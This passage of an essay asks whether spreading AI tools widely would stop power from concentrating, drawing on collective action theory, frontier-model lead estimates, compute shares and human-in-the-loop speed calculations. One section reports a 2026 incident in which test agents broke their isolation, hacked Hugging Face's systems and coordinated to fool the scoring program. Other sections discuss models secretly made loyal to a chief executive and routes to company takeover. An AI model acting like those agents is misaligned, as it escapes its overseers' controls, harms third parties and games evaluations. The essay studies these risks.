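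Organisers have more direct influence because they can reject statements that participants submit. Across Gelauff's conversations, they rejected about 45% of statements, though the rate in a typical conversation was much lower. Many of the rejected statements may have been repetitive or irrelevant, but Polis doesn't tell participants whether the organiser accepted their statement.

Widely available AI could help here. If the council published every resident's opinion, with names removed, a local newspaper could run them through a different model and ask why that model's summary mentioned taxes when the official one didn't. Opponents of the closure could write their own question. But this depends on someone making the council publish the opinions, and on the newspaper's model not having the same bias.

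### Legitimacy as a source of power

The evidence for AI-assisted deliberation is strongest for finding out what people want. The evidence that it helps people agree on a position is promising but comes mostly from small groups with little at stake. There is hardly any evidence on whether it helps people put a position into effect against opposition. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine's statements as proposals that people can accept or reject, and none of their participants had to enforce one. Beth Noveck, who directed a New York University laboratory that tracked public participation projects around the world, said in *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (Horton, 2018) that most of the projects don't bind governments. She thought this made it hard for them to win citizens' trust.

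Defenders of these tools can reply that this separates the steps too sharply, because public agreement is itself a kind of power. Noveck (2021) told the US Congress that involving the public through technology makes laws better and more legitimate. A government that ignores a fair and well-known consultation may lose votes, and its officials may become less willing to defend it.

Public agreement also creates common knowledge, meaning that people know something and know that everyone else knows it too. Suppose the president who lost the election orders 100 senior officials to keep working for him. Eighty of them would refuse if they expected at least 50 others to refuse, because he couldn't punish so many at once. But each thinks she is almost alone, so they all obey. A poll of the officials would change this only if the result were published and they all saw it. The 80 could then refuse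 the next morning, although none had changed her mind about the president. A large public consultation could have a similar effect if it showed that even most of his own voters wanted him to go.

Taiwan's experience partly supports this reply. vTaiwan gave officials a public agreement they could point to when they wrote the rules for Uber. But the government invited activists to build the platform only after they had occupied parliament, and in 2016 voters elected a president who had promised more transparency. The platform gained influence because protesters and voters already had some power over the government.

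Common knowledge also helps people only if they can act on it, and the 80 officials would have nothing to refuse if AI had already replaced them.

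## Many augmented people against one organisation staffed by AI

People who agree on a demand, and know that they agree, may still do nothing about it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins something that benefits all its members, such as lower rent or cleaner air, those who did no work benefit too, so each member has a reason to leave the work to the others. Economists call this free riding. An organisation staffed entirely by AI might not have this problem, which would give it an advantage over a crowd of augmented people with equally good tools.

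### Why large groups do too little

Suppose a tenant values an hour of her free time at $20, and spending it on campaigning would cut the total rent on her landlord's 5,000 flats by $100. The tenants as a group would gain more than the hour is worth to her, but her own share of the saving would be only two cents. If four businesses rented all the flats in equal shares, each would save $25, so any of them would gain by campaigning even if the other three did nothing. For this reason, Olson expected small groups to look after their common interests better than large ones.

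The landlord is in an even better position than the four businesses, because it keeps the whole $100 if it wins. Its shareholders could in theory leave the work to one another, but the board spends their money for them.

Organising a large group also takes work before the campaign begins. If a volunteer spends 15 minutes with each household, visiting all 5,000 takes 1,250 hours. Someone then has to keep the lists, call the meetings and settle the arguments. Olson thought that large groups usually needed individual rewards or penalties to get people to contribute. A union, for example, can reserve insurance for its members, or get employers to make membership a condition of the job.

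People cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. Each student who occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014 could have stayed at home and let the others do it. Anger, duty and loyalty to friends can outweigh two cents. But Olson's logic gives a good reason to expect a large group to use only part of its strength.

### What a coalition can beat

The contest function, which turns rivals' strengths into their chances of winning, shows how much of its strength a group can waste and still be likely to win. In the earlier example, a rival of strength 2 had a 47% chance against nine separate actors of strength 1 when decisiveness (m) was 3. If the nine combine perfectly, their strength is 9 and the rival's chance falls to 1.1%, which is 2³ / (2³ + 9³).

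The coalition would still have an even chance if free riding, arguments and duplicated work wasted 78% of its members' joint strength, because the remaining 22% comes to about 2. The table shows how the same coalition does against stronger rivals.

| Share of joint strength that is effective | Coalition's chance against a rival of 2 | Against a rival of 5 | Against a rival of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
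| 100% | 98.9% | 85% | 8% |
| 50% | 92% | 42% | 1% |
| 22% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |

Coordination can therefore overcome a small lead but not a large one. Against a rival with a strength of 20, even a perfect union of the nine wins only 8% of the time. If the contest were less decisive, with m equal to 1, the union would win 31% of the time.

More members would help too. A group of 90 that wasted 78% of its strength could still roughly match a rival as strong as 20 members cooperating perfectly. But Olson's argument suggests that larger groups waste a larger share of their strength, so a group with ten times as many members may be much less than ten times as strong.

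The coalition also has to form in time. If the rival starts at 2 and doubles its strength every six months while the nine stay as they are, it will equal their combined strength after about 13 months. If the nine take a year to notice the danger and another year to agree on a response, they will face a rival with a strength of 32.

### How states have responded to rising powers

Relations between states provide a long record of whether such coalitions form. Many scholars have expected states to resist any country that threatens to dominate them, by forming alliances or building up their own strength. Most of the evidence for this came from modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight case studies from elsewhere, including Assyria and its neighbours, the states that faced Rome, and ancient India and China. In these cases, one state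 repeatedly came to dominate the others.

These cases are not a random sample, so they don't show what share of all rising powers succeed, but they cast serious doubt on the claim that a balance of power is normal everywhere. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon draws a similar conclusion from four books. He thinks the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory but might support a weaker one, in which states often try to balance power but don't necessarily succeed.

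Olson's logic explains part of the failure. Every state benefits if somebody stops the rising power, but the states that fight bear the losses, so distant states leave the fighting to the neighbours. Some neighbours join the stronger side, either to share the spoils or because they would rather submit early than risk destruction. Kaufman and colleagues add that it is often unclear which state is the real threat, and an alliance against an old empire may help a new one to rise. Governments also find it hard to strengthen themselves quickly, because the necessary reforms take money or privileges away from powerful people at home.

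A rising power can deliberately make these problems worse. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compares China between 656 and 221 BC with Europe between 1495 and 1815. Both had frequent wars and shifting alliances. The state of Qin eventually conquered all its rivals in China, but no state did so in Europe. Hui argues that a state seeking domination can break up alliances with bribes and deception, and can reform its administration to raise more soldiers and taxes and get more out of the territory it conquers. She concludes that domination is as possible as a balance of power.

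The landlord could divide its opponents in the same way. Suppose it wants an extra $50 a month from each flat, and 200 households do most of the organising. It could quietly offer those 200 a rent freeze, giving up $10,000 a month while collecting an extra $240,000 from the other 4,800.

In some ways states were better placed to unite than ordinary users of AI are, and in other ways they were worse placed. These systems seldom had more than a few dozen important states, and those states had armies and professional envoys, so by Olson's reasoning they should have found it easier to unite than millions of people would. But ancient kings had no court to hold an ally to its promise and their messages took weeks to arrive, whereas citizens of a working democracy can sign enforceable contracts and reach one another in seconds.

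Two other explanations that Kaufman and colleagues discuss are less encouraging for the diffusion reply. One is that empires grew larger and more stable when their rulers found better methods of administration and faster ways to send messages, and AI could improve both. The other is that Europe kept its balance of power partly because strong newcomers, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered from the edges, so the weaker states didn't have to restrain the strongest one by themselves.

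### What an AI workforce could avoid

*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), by the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, describes an imagined company with no human staff. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever a single AI system will be and too little to what many of them could do together. A company that wants more good engineers today has to find and train them. If its best engineer were an AI system, the company could make a million copies, each with the same skills and judgement. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and give each copy a different project.

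Managers could be copies too. Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive can't supervise about 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on summaries that pass up through some 30,000 middle managers. Patel imagines copies of one AI executive replacing all the managers, reviewing every piece of work and sending what they learn back to a central system. The copies might exchange their internal representations directly instead of using words, which Patel thinks would almost eliminate misunderstandings.

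Such a company would also avoid the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own aims at their employer's expense. A tenant who campaigns for an hour gives up her own time for a benefit that goes mostly to others. An AI copy has no rent to pay or career to protect, so if its developers have given every copy the same goal, it loses nothing by doing its share. In terms of the coalition example, the company might use nearly all of its combined strength while its human opponents used a fifth of theirs. It could do this even if it kept a few people at the top, though removing people might also let it act faster.

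Patel is only "25% sure" that companies will work roughly like this, and he assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. He also warns that a company that plans everything internally still needs an outside test of its plans, which profits and losses now provide, and that a very large company may drift away from what its customers want. The principal-agent problem might also move rather than disappear. Shareholders would know roughly nothing about the business compared with an AI workforce that knew everything about it, so they would find it harder than before to tell whether the company was serving them.

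### Coordination among AI agents in July 2026

Some evidence of how AI agents coordinate in large numbers comes from an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

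OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to isolate them from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they worked together on ways to trick the program that scored the test.

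The agents organised themselves quickly. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 were using the board. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. This is the opposite of free riding, and it let the group reach results that no agent could have reached alone.

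They also made mistakes that are common in large organisations. The coordinating agent reported too much duplicated effort. More seriously, many agents wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained their answers. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers the test required, but they spent much of their later effort trying to get round this check, which OpenAI had never put in place, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell.

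The record was so large that the investigators had to sort through it with AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, so finer details could be wrong. The agents also came from several models. The incident is still good evidence that AI agents can overcome the obstacles Olson described. But it gives a ruler or an owner little reassurance, because the agents were cooperating on something OpenAI had tried to prevent. An organisation that relies on AI agents gains from their coordination only as long as they coordinate on what it wants.

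Opponents could exploit the errors that an organisation's AI workers share. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing a flaw in a plan. If three people review it independently, the chance that all of them miss it is one in a thousand. If three copies of one model review it with the same information, the chance could be close to 10%, because whatever misled the first may well mislead the others. The same would be true of a thousand copies. An opponent who found one mistake that the model reliably makes could use it against the entire workforce.

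People with different experience are less likely to all make the same mistake, which could be one of a crowd's main advantages. The crowd loses much of this advantage if everyone relies on the same few AI assistants. Variety may also help the AI systems themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025) quotes a paper by Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, and four co-authors. They argue that groups of weaker agents with complementary skills might develop general ability before any single system does. If so, an alliance of small firms or citizens' groups with different tools might not need the strongest model to compete. But one large company could assemble a similar group of agents without first having to persuade several owners to cooperate.

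### Agents that bargain for citizens

Krier thinks AI could help the many more than the few at the top. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who held that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because people have to find one another, negotiate and enforce the result. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines everyone having a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and can do most of this work almost instantly and at very little cost.

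One of Krier's examples is a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Suppose the extra pollution would be worth $5 million to the factory and would do $300 of harm to each resident, or $3 million in total. If the residents have a legal right to refuse, both sides would gain from a deal at, say, $4 million. But if negotiating with each household costs $250, the total of $2.5 million exceeds the $2 million the two sides would gain between them. If AI agents can negotiate for 50 cents per household, the total falls to $5,000. The residents' agents could immediately form a coalition and name a single price, which Krier describes as a "digital union" against concentrated wealth.

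Krier also proposes a way to deal with residents who hold out for more. Each would privately enter the lowest payment she would accept, and software would combine these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer of the same payment for everyone. Krier thinks this removes the reason to exaggerate, but it may not do so entirely, because if the payment has to satisfy everybody, the most demanding resident sets it. In the example, she could ask for $450 instead of $300, and the factory would still gain by paying everyone that amount. As a further safeguard, Krier suggests taxing the amount people claim, so that exaggerating costs them money.

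Other people working on AI and markets also expect coordination to become much easier. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes agents that find partners, negotiate and check agreements on people's behalf. He also commented on a draft of Krier's essay, so the two are not fully independent. *The Coasean Singularity* likewise predicts that agents will dramatically reduce the costs of doing business, but says the results depend on how capable the agents are and whether they work within one platform or across several. Both conditions matter in a struggle for power. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker agent got worse prices and didn't notice. If all the tenants' agents met on one company's platform, that company could stop them from meeting.

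Cheap agents reduce the cost of organising, which is one of the two obstacles Olson described, but they do less to prevent free riding. In the factory example, the residents are selling a right they already hold, so the coalition can pay only its members. Suppose instead that the law lets the factory pollute, and the extra emissions are worth only $2 million to it. The residents would gain by paying it $2.5 million to stop, or $250 each. But any resident who keeps her $250 breathes the same clean air as those who paid. Agents could arrange pledges that take effect only if enough people sign, which would protect people from paying for a campaign that fails, but each resident could still hope that enough others would sign without her.

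Krier acknowledges that it therefore matters a great deal who holds which right at the start, and he treats this as a question for constitutions and democratic politics. He also accepts that a poor farmer who needs money at once might sell a right cheaply, and he proposes public funding so that everyone can have at least a basic agent.

Krier's scheme faces a harder problem when the stronger side is the government. A court can make a factory pay what it promised, but nobody can force a ruler to keep his promises. If the president who lost the election offers to leave next year in return for an end to the general strike, the citizens' agents can negotiate excellent terms but can't hold him to them. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would give rulers more to lose by cheating. But he also says that the whole system needs a state to enforce contracts and protect people from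 violence, and he accepts that agents can't bargain with someone who intends to release a pathogen. His proposal could help citizens a great deal against a company under a fair government, but much less against whoever controls the government.

Making collective action easier could also make it less convincing. A reader who commented on Krier's essay pointed out that some effort is useful because it shows what people want or can do. The reader gave the example of job applications, which AI has made so easy to write that employers find it harder to choose between applicants. Protests work partly in the same way. If 5,000 tenants stand outside their landlord's office in the rain, the company learns that they care enough to give up an evening and might well withhold their rent. It learns much less from 5,000 threats sent by the tenants' AI agents, and may raise the rent to see how many tenants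 will risk eviction.

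## How a lead in the strongest models becomes a lead in power

Even well-organised tenants may lose if their landlord's AI is much better than theirs. So the diffusion reply also assumes that nobody has a far stronger model than everyone else. The leading AI companies were only months apart in late 2026, which seems to support that assumption. But a gap of a few months could matter far more if AI systems began to do most AI research.

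### Why a few months could be enough

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals who drive. Software developers already use AI to find and fix flaws in their code before attackers exploit them. If AI made financial fraud faster and harder to detect, auditors would need AI to catch it, and a country facing AI-run armed forces would need AI-run forces of its own. This protection works only if the defender's AI is roughly as good as the attacker's.

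In June 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, called ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable and judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. But if each generation of AI helps to build the next one much faster, a company could stay three months ahead while its lead in capability grows, because far more progress would fit into those three months. Cotra sees a good chance that whichever company leads when AI becomes as good as people at AI research would soon have a system vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

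If that company were Anthropic, Claude might be the only adequate protection against Claude. The company could sell the model, and the police and armed forces would come to depend on it. Cotra thinks that if the company had secretly made the model loyal to its chief executive, the government would in effect be relying on foreign double agents. The company could instead keep the model to itself and use a huge AI workforce to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

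As Cotra acknowledges, both outcomes depend on how sharply AI research speeds up, because a few months' lead stays small if progress stays gradual. She doesn't expect competition alone to solve the problem, and proposes legal remedies, such as making companies sell any model they use internally.

### Three months on a capability index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had been growing by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that pace, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival leads by about 4 points. The table shows what happens to the same three-month lead if progress speeds up.

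| Pace of progress | Gap in points | Similar distance between past models |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 4 | Half the step from o1 to GPT-5 |
| Twice as fast | 8 | o1 to GPT-5 (8 points) |
| Five times as fast | 19 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (17 points) |
| Ten times as fast | 38 | GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra (41 points) |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. So if AI progress were ten times faster, a company three months behind would be defending itself with something like GPT-4 against something like Astra.

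This can happen even if the follower doesn't slow down, though under increasing returns the leader might also lengthen its lead in months. If the lead stays at three months, the follower will reach the leader's present level in three months, so the main danger, as with any temporary lead, is that the leader does something irreversible in the meantime.

The index measures performance on tests. It leaves out money, computers, soldiers and legal authority, so a lead of 38 points doesn't show how much more power a company has. A lead of 4 points might determine who finds a flaw in a bank's software first, while even a 38-point lead might make no difference to a rent dispute if the tenant only needs to send a competent letter on time.

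### How close the leaders are

The best public model changes often. The ARC Prize Foundation scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July 2026 and OpenAI's Astra at 63% in September on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models cope with unfamiliar environments. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points on 7 September in an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. By 29 September, the newly released Claude Opus 5.5 led that index with 58.

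This turnover makes it harder for Anthropic or OpenAI to dominate the other. It does less to protect everyone else, because the lead keeps passing among the same few American companies.

Open models are further behind. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) covers a model that, according to Xiaomi, scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index in September, ahead of the other open models in its comparison. It was therefore about 12 points below Opus 5.5. (These points are on a different scale from Epoch's.)

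A gap in points doesn't convert neatly into months. In Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack puts the American lead over China in AI research at a few months. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, so open models probably also lag by months, though developers don't have to publish their best work. That lag seems tolerable today. But if it were six months and progress became ten times as fast, open models would be 75 points behind on Epoch's index, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4 and Astra.

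Comparisons of public models also leave out the models that companies already use internally. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic showed METR the scores of three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. Holding back an unsafe model is responsible, but it also means that only the company can use it.

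Rival laboratories also have unreleased models, so the gap between the companies' private models may be no wider than the gap between their public ones. The public is in a worse position than these rivals, because the newest model it can use may be a generation older than the one developers use to build the next model.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined data on how the company trains its models, as well as test results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

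Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of tests was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other uncertainties into account, METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By a simple calculation, without AI the company would have worked at only about 1.2 times its old pace (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

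Staff told METR that AI was advancing research mainly by assisting people, and was not yet contributing much entirely on its own. This is a problem for the argument that giving everyone AI tools would prevent the concentration of power, because this assistance may itself be widening the gap between the people who build AI and the people who use it. An accountant can use Claude to get through her work faster, while an Anthropic researcher can use a better, unreleased Claude to develop the next model faster.

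The estimate has serious weaknesses, some of which METR points out. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more kinds of research.

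The case for acceleration also depends partly on models that nobody outside the labs can test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise a steady pace. Epoch's index fits that reading, since its best score rose steadily by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. Anthropic had earlier estimated its own speed-up at 1.7, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models.

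METR gave little weight to the most dramatic claims. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They had put little effort into their answers, and a programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. In its August risk report, Anthropic had said that its models were not yet producing two years' progress in one. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had reached that pace by October.

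If Epoch's index moved like Anthropic's, doubling the pace would turn a three-month lead into about 8 points. That is far below 38, and Cotra's scenario needs much more acceleration than anyone has measured. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two.

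Outsiders may find it hard to tell when that happens. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Equal models and unequal workforces

Two organisations with the same model can have AI workforces of very different sizes, because every running copy needs computing power. Suppose a newspaper and a government ministry both use an open model that needs 20 chips per copy. The newspaper has 40 chips, enough for two copies, and the ministry has 4,000, enough for 200. Each copy can handle several tasks at once, but the ministry still has a hundred times as much AI labour. The newspaper might use both its copies to investigate one contract, while the ministry could use some of its copies to challenge every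 article the newspaper has published this year.

According to 80,000 Hours, many people expect leading AI projects to be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within the next decade. Christiano thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. If so, computing power would give a country much of the advantage that a large population gives it today.

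Parrack thinks computing power is already America's main advantage over China. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much of it available for AI, so even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. It could assign several AI defenders to every AI attacker that China fielded.

The advantage could be even larger in the computing power left over after research. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If China uses half a unit for research and the United States matches it, China has half a unit left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

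More computing power increases the output of some kinds of work proportionally, and others by less. Nine AI workers can check the networks of nine hospitals at once, but nine researchers may have to wait for the same experiment. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, and by the same rule, nine times the computing power would make research only about three times as fast.

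Even so, computing power can overcome a lead in models. Suppose a laboratory is three months behind but has enough computing power to do research 1.9 times as fast as the leader. It closes the gap by 0.9 months each month, so it catches up in a little over three months. This assumes that the leader's better model doesn't speed up the leader's own research, but Cotra expects that it will.

More computing power can also get better work from the same model. James Tillman, writing in the same newsletter, explains that early reasoning models stopped improving once they had used as much computing on a problem as they had in training. Some newer ones keep improving beyond that point. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to rebuild an existing program from scratch and was still making progress when it reached the limit of a billion tokens.

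Tillman also cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord of how much extra computing a model needs to match the improvement a person gets from thinking ten times as long. Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times as many tokens, and Opus 4.6 only 46 times as many. The margins of error are large, but if the trend is real, it's getting cheaper to improve a model's answers with extra computing, and a wealthy user of an open model may get results from it that most users never see. Tillman expects answers to be easiest to improve this way in fields where a model can recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics and hacking.

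A few owners hold most of the computing power, though the available figures are better for countries than for companies. If the United States and China together have 90% of it, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, and Parrack's ratio of American to Chinese computing power applies to the same machines, then the United States has about 81%, China about 9%, and the rest of the world 10%.

Within the United States, the company with the best model may not own the computers it needs. Anthropic reportedly rents data centres from SpaceX, which gives SpaceX some power over a company whose models compete with SpaceX's own. This spreads power a little, but only among very large companies.

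### Whether a lead would last

A leading company may be unable to keep its advantage. Parrack warns that China could take much or all of the American lead almost overnight by stealing a model's weights, copying research secrets or training its own models on the answers of American ones. He thinks the laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Christiano also sees a good chance that very powerful systems would leak or be stolen if a company delayed releasing them for safety reasons.

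Leaks weaken Cotra's scenario, since a company can't dominate everyone with a model that its rivals also have. But the most likely thief is a state with skilled hackers and large data centres. A theft might restore the balance of power between the United States and China while leaving the citizens of both countries as far behind as before. Stealing the model also doesn't give the thief the leader's computers, so one of them may still be able to run far more copies of it than the other.

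A leader could also try to make its advantage permanent before anyone caught up. In an October article in Forethought's newsletter, Jordan Stone considers whether the first country to build industry in space could keep others out. That country might station interceptors in orbit to destroy rivals' rockets at launch. Stone estimates that setting up enough interceptors to do this against today's launch sites would cost $150–390 billion. The United States could afford that, but rivals could overwhelm the interceptors with many launches, shoot them down or threaten war on Earth.

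The article gives an 85% chance that growth in space produces a big lead that others could still overcome, and a 5% chance that it lets one country dominate the rest. These are rough judgements, but they show how much a leader might still have to do after building the best model.

### Who could turn a lead into control

A company, a president and a dictator could all get far ahead in AI, but they would face different opposition. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus 2026, published by Forethought) estimates how likely each is to end up in control. It puts the overall chance that fewer than 25 people will come to control humanity's future at 23%.

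That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that both conditions hold would therefore put the probability of such an outcome at about 14% (0.6 × 0.23), plus the chance that it happens without both conditions holding.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government who allies with a leading AI company. The routes for an AI company's leader add up to only about 8%. These figures are largely one author's judgement, combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The ranking is more useful than the numbers because other people can examine the reason behind it.

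A company first has to get past its own government, which could notice the danger and has the means to stop it. The suspension of Fable 5 supports this, since Anthropic obeyed an order it publicly disagreed with. No AI company has an army or a police force to resist such an order.

Cotra's scenario casts doubt on both parts of that reason. Officials may not notice a model that a company uses only internally, especially if progress is so fast that they have only weeks to react. If the police and the armed forces already depend on the company's AI, officials may also have no reliable way to stop the company. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenarios, calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could effectively become dictator of the world.

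Yet in one of their own earlier scenarios, the government partly nationalised AI before any company could do this. A commenter on Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company takeover, and worried that the executive branch would then decide what the strongest models were loyal to and who could use them. A government that stops a company from dominating the country may take over the tools the company would have used.

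The autocratic route looks difficult now, since Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power. But nonplus is considering the whole century, and an autocracy could steal models and build data centres in that time. Wide distribution might even help it catch up, because a foreign government can download an open model as easily as a citizen can.

An alliance between an elected leader and an AI company removes the main protection against the company. Suppose a president gives the leading AI company government contracts and protection from lawsuits in return for exclusive use of its best internal model. Officials who noticed the danger would be reporting it to the president, who helped create it. Citizens with slightly older models could still expose the arrangement, and if the president needed their votes or the cooperation of civil servants, that might be enough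 to end it.

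## What happens when one actor replaces its people with autonomous AI

A balance of power between actors with equally good AI models can still break if one of them replaces its people with autonomous AI. The argument that giving everyone AI tools would prevent the concentration of power therefore also has to assume that every actor keeps using people to do its work, or that the balance would survive if one stopped.

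Suppose ten companies design military drones. They have the same AI model, the same number of chips and equally good engineers. At each company, AI does most of the design work, while the engineers choose what to build, check the results and approve each step. Then one company dismisses its engineers and lets the AI make those decisions too. Its directors still tell the system what they want, but they no longer need anyone below them to agree. Game theorists would call this company a defector, because it has abandoned a practice all ten had followed.

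### How much people slow the work down

Suppose a new design took 100 days when people did all the work. AI can now do 90 days of that work 50 times faster, in 1.8 days. A company whose people still do the other ten days of work at their own pace finishes in 11.8 days, about 8.5 times as fast as before. The defector's AI does all the work 50 times faster and finishes in two days. That makes the defector almost six times as fast as its rivals, although they all have the same AI.

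In general, if people do a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

The table keeps s at 50 and changes the share of the work that people do.

| Share of work at human pace | Speed-up | Defector's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 25 times as fast |
| 10% | 8.5 times | 5.9 times as fast |
| 3% | 20 times | 2.5 times as fast |
| 1% | 34 times | 1.5 times as fast |

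Better AI widens the gap. If the AI worked 500 times faster than people instead of 50, the companies that left 10% of the work to people would go from 8.5 times their old speed to 9.8 times, while the defector would go from 50 times to 500.

The nine rivals could cut the human share from 10% to 1% and nearly catch up without dismissing anyone. But engineers would then have one day to check a design instead of ten, and they might approve whatever the AI recommended. So competition could remove most of the human judgment from augmentation well before any company abandoned it.

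If only speed mattered, the contest function would give the defector a 96% chance of winning against nine separate rivals when decisiveness is 3. If the nine combined perfectly, the defector's chance would fall to 22%.

### What else takes time

The calculation assumes that people and AI take turns, but the engineers could check one design while the AI works on the next. With enough engineers, a rival could run six projects at once and produce as many designs a year as the defector, though each would still take almost 12 days. That delay might be fine for a company selling drones, but much worse for one trying to stop a cyberattack that changes every hour.

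It also assumes that nothing else holds up the work. Suppose ten of the original 100 days went on flight tests that nobody can speed up. The augmented companies would need 21.6 days (ten for people, ten for tests and 1.6 for AI), and the defector would need 11.8. The defector would then be 1.8 times as fast as they are, down from 5.9, and its chance of beating nine separate rivals would fall from 96% to 41%. If tests and permits took 30 of the original days, it would be about 1.3 times as fast.

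An actor that replaces its engineers with AI may design drones faster, but a finished design doesn't increase a factory's output. The actor may have to wait for parts, and a general may refuse to buy a weapon that no engineer has checked. If the law requires a qualified person to sign off on each design, the actor has to hire one or break the law. Replacing people with AI therefore gives the largest advantage in work that happens mostly on computers and needs no outsider's approval, such as hacking or financial trading.

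### Whether people still add something

The speed argument also depends on the defector losing nothing by removing its engineers. If the engineers catch mistakes that the AI would miss, the defector may produce drones faster but with more defects.

Something similar has already happened in chess. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and computers did better than the best humans or the best machines alone. The person's job was usually to decide which program to trust when several gave conflicting advice, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). The programs later became so strong that human help no longer made sense. Choosing between programs has since become useful again because the newer ones work on different principles, but another program now makes that choice.

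Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may not be a good guide to running a company. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives a broader picture by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

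The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the same researchers asked people to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

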